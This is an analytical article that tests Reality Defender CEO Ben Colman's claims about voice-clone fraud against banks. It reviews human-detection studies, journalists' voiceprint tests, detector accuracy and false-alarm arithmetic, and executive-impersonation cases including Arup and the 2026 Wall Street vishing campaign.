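# Ben Colman on voice cloning, impersonation fraud and the risk to banks

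## Who Ben Colman is and what he argues

Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular person. The result is a kind of deepfake, meaning audio, video or images that AI has made or altered to show someone saying or doing something they did not. Banks have more reason than most businesses to worry about voice cloning, because much of banking still happens by telephone. Customers call to reset passwords and move money, and employees take instructions from managers whose voices they know.

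Ben Colman has been warning banks about cloned voices since at least early 2023. He is co-founder and chief executive of Reality Defender, a US company whose software scores audio, video and images for signs of AI generation. Before that he led cybersecurity commercialization at Goldman Sachs, worked at Google and advised US government agencies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ben Colman* profile. In *Five Seconds to Fraud*, an episode of the podcast Cyber Sentries that was online by April 2026, he said that Reality Defender began about six years earlier as a nonprofit research project and that JPMorgan was one of its first clients. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2024. He recalled on the podcast Banking on Information that his company presented a clone of Senator Richard Blumenthal's voice there, with the senator's permission. In 2025 he sent his *Comment on FINRA Regulatory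 Notice 25-07* to FINRA, the body that writes and enforces rules for US broker-dealers.

Colman's company, Reality Defender, sells the remedy he recommends. Its products include RealCall, which analyzes audio in contact centers, and RealMeeting, which analyzes audio and video in Microsoft Teams meetings.

### How a voice clone works

A cloning model has already learned from recordings of many speakers how text turns into sound, including how syllables run together, where people pause and how pitch drops at the end of a sentence. To copy a particular voice, the system reduces a short recording of it to a numerical description of features such as pitch, timbre and accent, then generates new speech that fits the description. Some recent systems work more like a chatbot. They break speech into small coded units and predict each unit from the ones before, starting with those in the recording.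 Either way, a short recording can be enough because it only has to identify the voice.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 volunteers for an experiment on listeners, reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They gave ElevenLabs, a commercial service, each volunteer's recorded responses to two prompts, then transcripts of the volunteer's other responses. The service returned the words in those transcripts, spoken in a synthetic copy of the volunteer's voice.

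With text-to-speech, a criminal can prepare audio in advance. This works for a voicemail but tends to fail at the first unexpected question. With voice conversion, the criminal speaks and software changes the voice to the target's while keeping the words and timing, quickly enough to hold a conversation. Colman told Cyber Sentries about a crude forerunner from an earlier job. Before a wire transfer of tens of millions of dollars, a client joined a call to confirm it, and twenty minutes in, the client's voice changed. The speaker was the company's chief technology officer, using a voice changer.

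A cloned voice need not fill the whole call. In Deloitte's *The democratization of deepfake technology brings new perils for business*, a 2024 podcast, Colman repeated a story from a bank's head of cybersecurity. A real customer rang, passed every check and ordered a real transfer, but someone who had compromised the line used a clone to replace the few seconds in which the customer read out the account number. The story is secondhand and the bank is unnamed, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does illustrate why Colman wants software to check the whole call and not just the greeting. But a one-time code that the customer had forgotten to bring exposed the fraud, which is less convenient for his argument.

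Colman's figures for how much audio a criminal needs to clone a voice have varied widely. In June 2024 he told Witts (2024), in the interview *The Danger Of AI Deepfakes With Reality Defender CEO Ben Colman*, that it takes "less than ten seconds". His later post *Why Financial Institutions Need Voice Deepfake Detection Now* gives "just a few minutes of recorded speech". The post is undated but probably from 2025, since it looks back on a 2024 fraud and an archived copy dates from December 2025. *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*, his July 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, gives 20 to 30 seconds. In April 2026 he told Cyber Sentries that less than five seconds "can make a perfect voice match".

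These numbers do not fall in order, and they probably do not measure the same thing, since the audio needed for a recognizable imitation differs from the audio needed for a clone that can fool a suspicious listener. Colman's most careful version of the claim is in Colman (2025), *5 ways voice AI detection is reshaping financial security*, published in April 2025 and revised in November 2026. It cites a three-second demonstration by Microsoft Research and adds that this was a research system, not a public tool. The amount of audio needed hardly matters for a chief executive with hours of interviews online. It matters more for an ordinary bank customer, whose public recordings may consist only of a voicemail greeting.

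### The argument

Colman set out his case most fully in *Wall Street's Phone Calls Prove a Voice is No Longer Proof*, a post about people who posed as colleagues when calling employees of large US investment firms. The post is undated, but he published it between 6 August 2026, the date of a Gartner note it cites, and 11 August, the date of the first archived copy.

Colman writes that impersonation by telephone is decades old but has become cheaper. He cites the president of Align Managed Services, which handles security for hedge funds, who told Bloomberg that attackers who once hit 50 firms in a campaign can now reach a thousand. Colman argues that nobody can learn to detect a well-made synthetic voice by ear, because its makers built it to reproduce the tone and cadence that people trust. Over two decades, he writes, firms added sender checks to email, extra factors to logins and encryption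 to file transfers, but the live call "got nothing" and people still treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. He concludes that software has to check the call while it is happening, early enough to stop an employee from sending the money.

The last step doesn't follow from the first three alone, because if a voice proves nothing, a firm could stop accepting it. Colman says the research firm Gartner recommended much of this, advising firms to add verification to their riskiest processes and, where possible, forbid anyone to authorize them by voice. He calls this "the right shape of response" but says finance will keep running on voice approvals anyway. His case for detection therefore depends on a forecast that firms will be slow to change their habits. The forecast is plausible, though it also suits his business of selling detectors.

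He is less convincing on the alternatives. He groups callbacks and code words with awareness training and complains that they require "a human to hear something built specifically to be unhearable". That criticism applies to training people to listen for fakes, but not to calling back on a number already on file, which works however good the clone is, provided the criminal does not also control that phone. Colman himself listed callbacks to pre-verified numbers and agreed "safe words" among best practices in his July 2025 article.

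A bank wants to know who is calling, but Colman explained on Banking on Information that Reality Defender's software checks only for signs of AI in the voice or face. It does not check identity, so a human impostor speaking in an unaltered voice should pass.

### Can people hear the difference?

Colman usually states the second step in absolute terms. "Humans just cannot tell the difference, even the PhDs in our team," he said on the same podcast, in an episode online by April 2025. The figures he gives are less absolute and need some explanation.

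In the World Economic Forum article, Colman wrote that human ability to identify deepfakes "hovers at just 55-60%", but he did not name the study. The figure probably comes from *As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis in which Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, though nothing confirms this. Participants' overall accuracy was 55.54% across images, text, video and audio. For audio alone it was 62.08%, but that average comes from only eight results and has an interval from 38% to 83%, so it is a poor guide to how well people would detect any particular clone.

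The November 2026 revision of *5 ways voice AI detection is reshaping financial security* gives a more striking figure, 37.5% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. It comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 people listened to 16 short scam-call openings. Half were recordings of two human speakers and half used two stock synthetic voices. None of the voices was a clone, so the experiment did not test whether people can detect an imitation of someone. The score was low partly because, for five of the eight human recordings, most listeners answered AI. The human speakers were reading a script with the "uh"s and "um"s written in, which may have made them sound artificial. A study with 22 listeners and four voices is weak support for a claim about bank customers or staff.

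Experiments with actual clones provide better evidence. Barrington and colleagues asked 300 people to label single clips as real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and they did better on longer clips and unscripted speech. A separate group of 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely gave that answer for two different people with similar voices. This second test is closer to a fraudulent call because nobody had told the listeners that AI was involved, and an employee answering the phone isn't usually listening for a fake.

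Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, came nearest to confirming Colman's absolute version. They made clones of 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each and mixed them with real recordings. Fifty listeners called 62% of the real voices human and 58% of the clones human. To separate true discrimination from a habit of answering "human", the researchers used a measure called d′ (d-prime):

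d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of AI voices called human)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means that listeners cannot tell the two apart. For clones, d′ averaged 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A follow-up experiment gave 0.13, just detectably above zero. Listeners could still pick out generic AI voices that copied nobody, and the first group to hear them scored 1.30. The conditions favored the clones, because the researchers removed breaths and background noise from every clip, real or synthetic, and regenerated any clone with an obvious flaw.

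The largest study suggests that people are moderately good at spotting fake speech and have not become much worse at it. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game, using fakes from 138 systems. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice generation.) Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, against 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, even though the game presented the hardest fakes more often. They caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial systems, which criminals can easily obtain. Players had clearly become worse at recognizing real speech, accepting 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7%.

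That drop matters to a bank as much as the missed fakes do, because an agent who performed like these players would wrongly suspect more than a third of honest callers. Practice improved accuracy only a little, from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than fifteen, and the improvement leveled off after about twenty.

The sparse evidence available does not suggest that knowing a speaker's voice, as colleagues do, helps people detect a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants correctly identified a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. The same review puts accuracy between 60% and 80% in a large share of studies.

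So "cannot tell the difference" overstates the general finding, and Colman relies too heavily on the 37.5% figure. But the practical point holds, because even people who have been told to expect fakes and have nothing else to concentrate on miss between a quarter and more than half of them, an error rate no bank would accept from any other security control.

### From "no voice clone gets through" to "a layer"

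Colman and his company, Reality Defender, made stronger claims for detection software as 2023 went on. In March, in Reality Defender's *Navigating the Banking World in the Age of Voice Deepfakes* (2023), he called detection an "extra barrier of protection" and looked forward to voice deepfake fraud becoming "a thing of the past". In November, the company said in *Voice Clones* (2023) that its models would work alongside voiceprints (stored profiles that a bank compares with a caller's voice) and other existing checks "to ensure no voice clone gets through". This promise covered clones made by any method, including future ones.

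By 2024 he was more cautious about detection. He told Deloitte that there was "no silver bullet" and that detection was "just one of the tools" a company needs. He used the silver-bullet line again on Banking on Information, while arguing that his own tool was the most important one. In July 2025 he conceded that perfect detection "may remain elusive". In the August 2026 post he wrote, "Detection is a layer, not authentication." He said it raises the odds of catching a fraudulent call but is no guarantee, and does not cover a call to an employee's personal cellphone.

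In 2026 Colman still presented detection as an addition to a bank's other defenses, as both of the 2023 posts had, but he dropped the promise that it would catch everything. His newer claim, that detection "raises the odds", is more believable but harder to check, because a single missed clone would no longer disprove it. The claim means little until a bank knows how many clones the software misses on its own phone lines and how many genuine customers it flags by mistake.

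## Cloned customer voices at bank call centers

Banks usually identify a caller with some combination of a voiceprint, personal questions and a one-time code. Cloning threatens the voiceprint far more than the other two.

To set up a voiceprint, a customer phones the bank, proves their identity in the usual way and agrees to a recording, according to Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID*. Software turns the recording into a numerical profile. On later calls the customer says a set phrase, and the software measures how closely the new sample matches the profile. A voice clone directly attacks this check, which requires only that the caller sound like the customer.

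A cloned voice doesn't help a criminal answer a personal question, such as the customer's date of birth, or supply a one-time code. Stolen data often includes the personal answers. To get past the code check, the criminal needs the customer's phone, or has to trick the customer into reading out the code or an agent into skipping the check.

Colman tends not to distinguish between these checks. In his undated post on why banks need detection, he listed voiceprints, personal questions and multi-factor authentication (which adds a second proof, such as a code) as defenses that cannot keep up with cloning. He argued that they depend on the voice on the line being human. That is true of a voiceprint, but a code sent to a phone works the same way whatever the caller sounds like.

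### Tests by journalists

In his November 2023 post for Reality Defender, Colman wrote that relying on voiceprints alone is "no longer a viable option" for banks. He pointed to "well-publicized experiments" in which journalists and researchers had gotten past voiceprint checks.

Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023) describes one of the best-known cases. The reporter uploaded about five minutes of speech to ElevenLabs, which made a clone for free. Lloyds Bank's automated phone system rejected the clone several times, and accepted it only after the reporter had ElevenLabs read longer passages, which made the cadence more natural. On the successful call, the reporter typed in a date of birth, played the clone saying "my voice is my password" and got access to balances and recent transactions.

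The BBC repeated the exercise in 2024. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl described getting into her own accounts at Santander and Halifax with a clone that an expert had made from a radio interview. The clone worked through studio speakers and later through an iPad at home. But she was calling from her registered phone, which Santander's system recognized, and she concluded that a criminal would have had to steal the phone and keep it unlocked. Criminals can fake the number a call appears to come from, but she did not test whether that would have worked.

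Lloyds told Vice that its voice check was optional, was more secure than personal questions and had led to a significant drop in phone-banking fraud. It said it had seen no case of anyone using a synthetic voice to defraud its customers. Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud through its voice check and that it made further checks depending on what a caller wanted to do. Halifax, part of the same group as Lloyds, gave nearly the same statement as Lloyds.

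These replies are better than they sound. The answers to personal questions are for sale in bulk, so a voiceprint can be an improvement even if a determined attacker can beat it. The reporters also got only information and didn't move any money. But information can help a fraudster. Vahl mentions a woman who trusted a caller posing as her bank because he knew her transactions.

Still, the tests support Colman's narrower claim about voiceprints *alone*. *The $603,000 problem* (Colman, 2025) cites further support from the University of Waterloo, where researchers got past voice authentication systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. That figure was the best case. A bank could make such an attack harder by allowing fewer attempts, though Lloyds evidently let the Vice reporter keep trying.

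### Confirmed thefts

In March 2023 Colman also wrote for Reality Defender that criminals with off-the-shelf software were impersonating bank clients, getting past the banks' controls and moving "millions of dollars at a time". He named no bank, client or case.

In one known case of that size, a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates approved $35 million in transfers in January 2020 after a call from what sounded like a company director, according to AI Business' *UAE Authorities Request US Help in Tracking Down 'Deep Voice' Scammers*. The manager had spoken to the director before, and emails from the supposed director and a lawyer backed up the story. Investigators concluded that the criminals had used "deep voice" technology, and the AI Incident Database entry describes a scheme with at least 17 defendants. But the client was a company, and the article mentions no voiceprint check. The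 criminals persuaded the bank to make the transfers rather than taking control of the account.

Reports from call centers are much less dramatic. The New York Times' *Voice Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Balance* (2023) opens with Clive Kabatznik, a Florida investor. Someone used a clone of his voice to call his banker at Bank of America. The attempt failed when the banker hung up on the voice, which had repeated itself and talked over her in garbled phrases, according to the NZ Herald reprint.

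The same article quotes the head of Pindrop, a voice-security company that had reviewed more than five billion calls to financial firms over a decade. He said each call center typically received between 1,000 and 10,000 calls from fraudsters a year, but synthetic voices accounted for only "a handful". Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary that sells voiceprint systems, knew of one successful breach of a customer, which took the attacker more than a dozen attempts. Pindrop's low figure is more persuasive than Nuance's because Pindrop sells detection and so had an interest in playing up the problem, while Nuance had an interest in playing it down.

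Ramsey's *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* reports a more recent warning about another method. National Trading Standards, a UK consumer-protection body, said it had found criminals recording people during fake "lifestyle survey" calls, then using clones of their voices to set up direct debits. The warning doesn't include the number of victims. A fraudulent direct debit takes money from an account without giving the criminal control of it.

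There appear to be no publicly confirmed account takeovers in which a criminal used a cloned voice to pass a named bank's voiceprint check. Nuance's breach comes closest, but the company identified neither the customer nor a loss. FS-ISAC's *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector*, a guide from the finance industry's body for sharing security information, also lacks such a case. Its example of a cloned bank customer is a Wall Street Journal reporter who fooled her own bank, although its example of executive impersonation is a real $25 million theft.

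The true number is probably higher. A successful clone looks like a genuine customer in the bank's records, and banks have little reason to publicize the frauds they discover. The Pindrop and Nuance figures also date from 2023, and cloning tools have improved a lot since then. The scale of the problem is therefore uncertain, but Colman wrote as if he knew it.

### The survey figures

Colman fills some of this gap with surveys. In the undated post, he wrote that 23% of financial institutions were "losing over $1 million per voice deepfake breach", and credited Regula, which sells identity-verification technology. Regula's *Deepfake Fraud Costs the Financial Sector an Average of $600,000* (2024) describes an online survey of 575 business decision-makers in seven sectors and five countries. Of the financial organizations, 23% reported losing more than $1 million in total, rather than per breach,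 to AI-generated fraud, which included video as well as audio. Regula's announcement does not give the number of respondents who worked in finance.

The October 2026 revision of *The $603,000 problem* fixes most of this. Colman now gives the size of the sample and no longer writes "per breach". He adds that much of the fraud "runs through the voice channel", but Regula's announcement has no breakdown to support this.

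He also wrote that 91% of US banks were reevaluating voice authentication for high-value clients. The figure comes from BioCatch's *2024 AI, Fraud, and Financial Crime Survey* (2024), which covered 600 managers at financial companies in 11 countries. Only 200 were in North America, which included Canada. The 91% is the share of all 600 managers whose organizations were "re-thinking" voice verification for "big customers", which could mean anything from discussing it to dropping it. The survey also found that biometrics would remain the most widely adopted way to authenticate bank customers in 2024. BioCatch sells a competing method that identifies customers by how they type and navigate.

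The direction of the claim is probably right, even if the number is wrong. In 2025, American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* also reported that banks were reconsidering how much they could rely on biometrics.

### Scoring a call without a voiceprint

Unlike voiceprint software, a detector looks for traces of speech generation, whoever the voice belongs to.

Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, describe how three such detectors work. (The researchers are at Microsoft, Nuance's parent.) Software first removes the silences from the audio. In the simplest detector, it then converts the speech into a spectrogram, which maps how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. The other two use a large model that has already learned general features of speech. A neural network trained on hundreds of thousands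 of labeled clips, real and synthetic, then produces two numbers, and the detector combines them into a score:

score = 0.5 × (output for "synthetic" − output for "genuine")

A higher score means the speech is more likely to be synthetic. The bank sets the score above which a call triggers an alert. Lowering that threshold catches more clones but also flags more genuine customers.

In *Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy*, Male (2026), a marketing manager at Reality Defender, writes that the company's call-center product, RealCall, needs no enrollment and stores no voiceprints. RealCall can therefore check a customer's first call, and the bank avoids the legal risk of storing biometric data. Vice reported that lawyers had sued a group of US financial institutions over voiceprints under a California privacy law.

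Colman prefers this approach to watermarking, in which a voice generator hides an identifying signal in its output. In a 2024 Senate appearance, he objected that watermarks assume "all the bad actors will follow the same rules" (transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI*, 2025). Reality Defender instead infers from the media itself whether AI made it. Colman said the company assumes it will never learn whether AI really made a given file, so it reports a probability, such as 95% or 62%, as "one signal among many".

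Other witnesses viewed watermarks more favorably. Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble AI generates voices, called them a readily available solution. Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, another detection company, thought visible labels solved little but wanted invisible watermarks used alongside detection.

For a bank, Colman has the better argument. A criminal can pick a generator that adds no watermark, so audio without one may still be cloned. Finding a watermark would still be useful, since criminals may use commercial services, as the Vice reporter did, but the watermark would have to survive the telephone line. Detectors have a similar weakness, because a criminal can also pick a generator they weren't trained on. Male acknowledges that detectors tuned to known attacks tend to perform poorly against unknown ones.

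### Accuracy on paper and on the telephone

Biometric Update's *How a global bank mitigates contact center deepfake threats*, an advertisement for a Reality Defender report, says that a large bank detected deepfakes "with 99.99% accuracy". The advertisement does not explain how this accuracy was measured.

Reality Defender's *How a global bank defends contact centers against deepfake threats*, a case study of what appears to be the same bank, gives more detail but no error rates. The software analyzed over 1.7 million customer calls in 2024, detected about 960 synthetic ones and sent results to about 600 staff. The company writes that synthetic calls had been getting past the bank's voiceprints and even its callbacks, but it does not explain how or report any resulting loss at the bank.

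Accuracy is nearly meaningless when so few calls are synthetic. If the 960 were the only synthetic calls, they made up 0.06% of the total, and software that never flagged anything would have been 99.94% accurate.

If 960 was the total number of alerts in the case study, the false alarm rate cannot have been much above 0.06%. That rate is very low, which is encouraging, but a detector can achieve it by flagging only the most obvious fakes, and the case study does not report how many clones the detector missed.

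Colman's own figures from 2025 are much lower. In his World Economic Forum article, he wrote that real-time systems analyzing voice, video and behavior reach 94–96% accuracy "under optimal conditions", and that leading detectors show "45-50% accuracy drops" on real-world deepfakes. He named no study for either figure, and the source of the first is unclear.

The second almost certainly comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested detectors on material that users of social media and a detection website had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. Open-source models' AUC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on earlier benchmarks.

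AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item, which is different from accuracy. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a fall of about half from nearly 1 means the models were close to guessing. That is worse than Colman's wording suggests.

Those were free research models, and commercial ones did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from seven suppliers, including Reality Defender, but their contracts barred them from revealing which result belonged to which company. None reached 90% accuracy, according to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The audio results may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because when the researchers could not trace a clip to its source, they labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

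Social media clips are also a poor substitute for bank calls. A telephone line discards the high frequencies that carry much of the evidence of synthesis, and playing a clone through a loudspeaker distorts it further. To test detectors under these conditions, Delgado and colleagues had eighty people role-play honest and fraudulent calls to call-center agents, using a variety of phones and ten speech generators. Those playing fraudsters either fed synthetic speech directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. The researchers kept these recordings out of the detectors' training.

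At a 1% false alarm rate, the best all-round detector caught 88.2% of the synthetic speech fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of the synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker. These are averages over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech, so they are relevant to detection during a live call. Training on audio that had passed through real phones greatly improved detection and allowed a small model to beat much larger ones trained only on ordinary datasets.

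Male cites this study as a warning about laboratory figures, writing that an error rate under 5% in the lab became a 23.7% miss rate on real handsets. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a threshold at which misses and false alarms are equally common, and the second from a threshold fixed at 1% false alarms. The telephone is a harder setting mainly when a loudspeaker is involved. With false alarms at 1% in both settings, the detector missed 15.3% of the laboratory clips, 23.7% of the loudspeaker calls and 11.8% of the calls with directly fed audio.

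### False alarms

Colman told the Senate hearing that banks were already scanning "every single phone call". At that scale, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose a bank receives one million calls, 100 of which use cloned voices. A detector that catches 95% of clones and has a 1% false alarm rate would correctly flag 95 calls and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine ones.

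| False alarm rate | Clones caught | Genuine calls flagged | Share of alerts that are clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Even at 0.01%, about half of alerts are wrong. The table's assumption that the detector still catches 95% of clones as the threshold rises is also optimistic, because a detector normally misses more clones at a stricter threshold.

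Male does a similar calculation for a million calls, of which 2% are AI-generated. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of human callers produces 19,000 correct alerts and 29,400 false ones. Male argues that a company would need a false alarm rate of 0.1% to defend refusing calls automatically, and admits that no detector achieves this "out of the box". This admission is unusually frank for a detection company, and much more useful to a bank than the 99.99% figure.

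The harm from a false alarm depends on what the bank does next. If an alert only prompts an agent to request a one-time code, 9,999 honest customers lose a little time. Treating them as criminals would be far worse, as the Kabatznik case suggests. After the fake calls, his banker stopped answering the real Kabatznik too, and according to the NZ Herald reprint, they took about ten days to get back in touch.

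### AI callers that are not criminals

In 2026 Reality Defender began warning about a different kind of synthetic caller, the automated AI agent. The company warned in July that these callers can pass for legitimate customers, take up support staff's time and distort fraud figures (McConvey, 2026, *The agentic caller always rings at scale*). In a guide, it proposes identifying them before they reach an employee, then rerouting, flagging or ending the call.

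By November the company was arguing against ending such calls by default. Male writes that AI agents make up 3–5% of incoming calls across Reality Defender's deployments and that most do legitimate work for a customer or business partner, such as checking a balance. That share comes from the company's own clients, and many of the examples involve health insurance or travel, so the figure may not apply to banks.

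If it does, synthetic speech becomes a weaker sign of fraud. In the illustration above, 3–5% would mean 30,000 to 50,000 AI callers for every 100 clones. Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag them all, and only one alert in 300 to 500 would be a clone.

A voiceprint could help narrow these down. A good clone should match the customer's profile and an assistant speaking in a stock voice should not, so a synthetic call that matches deserves particular suspicion. Colman now recommends using the two checks together, though for the simpler reason that a clone can pass the voiceprint check. The combination would work only for enrolled customers, and it would fail if people began letting their assistants speak in a copy of their own voice.

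## Impersonated executives and colleagues, from Hong Kong to Wall Street

A bank can check a customer's voice against a voiceprint, but an employee who gets a call from the boss usually has to judge the voice from memory. Criminals exploit this in executive impersonation, posing as a senior manager to get an employee to pay money or grant access. Colman's best-known example is a fraud on the engineering firm Arup.

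### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message requesting a secret transaction, which seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected a scam, but stopped doubting after joining a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Over the following days the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with headquarters.

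Hong Kong police announced the case in February without naming the company. Arup identified itself as the company in May. It confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images but said they had not compromised its internal systems.

Colman says "weeks" passed before anyone discovered the fraud, but police say it was discovered about a week after the first message. His version makes the deception sound harder to detect than it was, since one inquiry to headquarters ended it.

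Retellings rarely mention that, according to police, the employee had no real conversation with the figures on screen. They asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave orders and ended the meeting abruptly. Baron Chan, the police officer who presented the case, said he believed the criminals had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices.

If Chan was right, the Arup employee watched something closer to a prerecorded video than the live discussion with deepfaked colleagues that is commonly described. A prerecorded video is much easier to make because nobody has to generate several convincing faces in real time. It is also easier to expose because the people in it can't answer an unexpected question.

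Chan was stating a belief, not a forensic finding. Police also said that the criminals kept in touch afterwards through messages, emails and one-to-one video calls, which are harder to explain with prepared clips. Still, the Arup case is good evidence that criminals could fool a finance department in early 2024 without convincing live video deepfakes, so it does little to show that live deepfakes were good enough to do so.

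The employee had also sensibly treated the first message as suspect until a second channel backed it up, but the criminals had arranged that channel too.

### Ferrari, WPP, Retool and a cryptocurrency scam

Colman's other examples vary in how much the victims confirmed.

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A caller then phoned, imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent well. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. People who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg gave this account and said the caller used AI. Ferrari declined to comment.

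The advertising group WPP did confirm an attempt, which became public in May 2024. Criminals opened a WhatsApp account with a photograph of Mark Read, then the chief executive, and used it to set up a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of WPP's agencies. According to Read's warning to colleagues, they used a voice clone and YouTube footage in the meeting and impersonated Read off camera through the chat window. The attempt failed, and WPP credited the vigilance of its staff. The method resembles the one Chan described in Hong Kong, which also combined public footage with AI-generated audio.

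Attackers breached the software company Retool in August 2023. An employee followed a link in a text message supposedly from IT and entered login details on a fake page. A caller then posed as a member of the IT team and persuaded the employee, who had grown suspicious during the call, to give up another login code. Retool said the caller had used a deepfake of a real colleague's voice, but did not explain in its public account how it knew. The attackers then took over the accounts of 27 Retool customers, all in the cryptocurrency business.

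In the last case, a later scam in Hong Kong, the victim lost about HK$145 million in cryptocurrency. Police confirmed that the fraudster had used AI to imitate a finance manager's voice in WhatsApp messages about buying cryptocurrency-mining machines. The voice messages were recordings, so there was no live call to scan.

### The August 2026 calls

Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that hackers had tried to get into the systems of four large hedge funds (Point72, Two Sigma, Citadel and Millennium) and several private equity firms (Parmar, Burton and Natarajan, 2026, *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks*). Point72 told investors that it was still reviewing the incident but that no client information seemed to be missing. Two Sigma said it saw no impact on its data or systems.

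Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the attack featured voice phishing, in which criminals "use technology to mimic voices". Voice phishing means deceiving someone by telephone into giving up money, credentials or access, and it doesn't require mimicry. The quoted phrase reads more like a mistaken definition than a description of what any employee heard. The article's other mention of mimicry came from the president of Align Managed Services, who was talking about what hackers can do in general.

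Other accounts made two claims that are not in the Bloomberg report. Cohen (2026), in *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks*, wrote that the hackers had "used AI voice cloning". According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Attacks Target Major Wall Street Firms* (2026), they had also impersonated executives.

On 6 August, Google's threat researchers published a post about an extortion group they call UNC6671, which first operated as BlackFile. According to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*, the group's callers pose as IT help-desk staff, often ring employees' personal cellphones, and lure them to fake login pages by telling them about an urgent security change. Its latest targets were in financial services, private equity and professional services.

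#### Were these the same attacks?

Google did not name the targets, but eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Blackstone, CME and Other Wall Street Firms in Phone-Based Scam* (2026) reports that Reuters found signs in data from Google and internet intelligence platforms that the campaign had targeted Two Sigma and Citadel. Some of the malicious websites had addresses tailored to particular companies.

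The evidence for Point72 and Millennium is weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Hackers hit Wall Street's biggest names with a phone-call scam*, lists all four funds as targets of UNC6671 but doesn't explain how anyone established this. But Bloomberg's sources described the attempts on the four funds as one assault, and Two Sigma referred to a single campaign against itself "and other investment managers". The attacks on Two Sigma and Citadel were therefore very likely part of the campaign Google described, and the attacks on Point72 and Millennium probably were too.

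The Bloomberg article mentions a June post by Google about attacks on law firms, in which some criminals walked into offices posing as IT workers. The post appears to be *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which concerns a different group, UNC3753.

#### How a call worked

Okta, whose login service the group often targets, gives the most detailed account of the operation. *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (Diallo, 2026) describes Work Panel, a web application for running voice phishing campaigns. GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* identifies Work Panel as the tool UNC6671 uses.

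A caller types a company's email domain into Work Panel, which returns a list of employees with their job titles and direct phone numbers, drawn from a commercial contact database. The caller phones one of them and says they must set up a passkey or update their login security that day. In some cases the employee's phone displays the real help desk's number.

The employee then opens a copy of the company's login page. A manager, whom the employee never hears, watches the session and chooses which page appears next to match the caller's script. When the employee enters a password, the attackers type it into the real login page. The real page asks for a second proof, such as a code or a tap on a phone, and the employee supplies that too, thinking it is part of the setup. *Welcome to BlackFile*, Google's earlier post on the group, reports that the attackers immediately register a device of their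 own so they can get back in (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026). They then copy the company's files and demand a ransom.

Google's Austin Larsen told CyberScoop, for *Details emerge on BlackFile's recent attacks on financial companies*, that the group uses hundreds of hired callers, while fewer than a dozen people run the core operation. Diallo writes that callers cannot see the passwords they help to steal, so they cannot sell them elsewhere. Recruiters have advertised on Telegram for fluent English speakers.

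Some callers could still have used a clone. Voice conversion also needs a human speaker, and Work Panel leaves the calling to separate software, where a voice changer could run unnoticed. But none of these accounts of the group mentions cloned voices, and a clone would probably add little, because few people at a large firm know what the help desk staff sound like.

AI probably played a part, though not in the phone calls. Diallo thinks Work Panel was probably built with substantial help from AI coding tools, partly because its design looks like those tools' default output.

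#### Colman's reading

In his August post on the calls, Colman writes that the attackers reportedly posed as "colleagues they knew". That detail isn't in the Bloomberg report, and it doesn't fit Google's description of strangers claiming to be from IT.

Colman never quite says that the callers used AI. But his lesson, that a familiar voice is no longer proof, applies only if the employees trusted a voice they recognized. According to the better evidence, they trusted a job title, a plausible reason for calling and perhaps the phone number on their screen.

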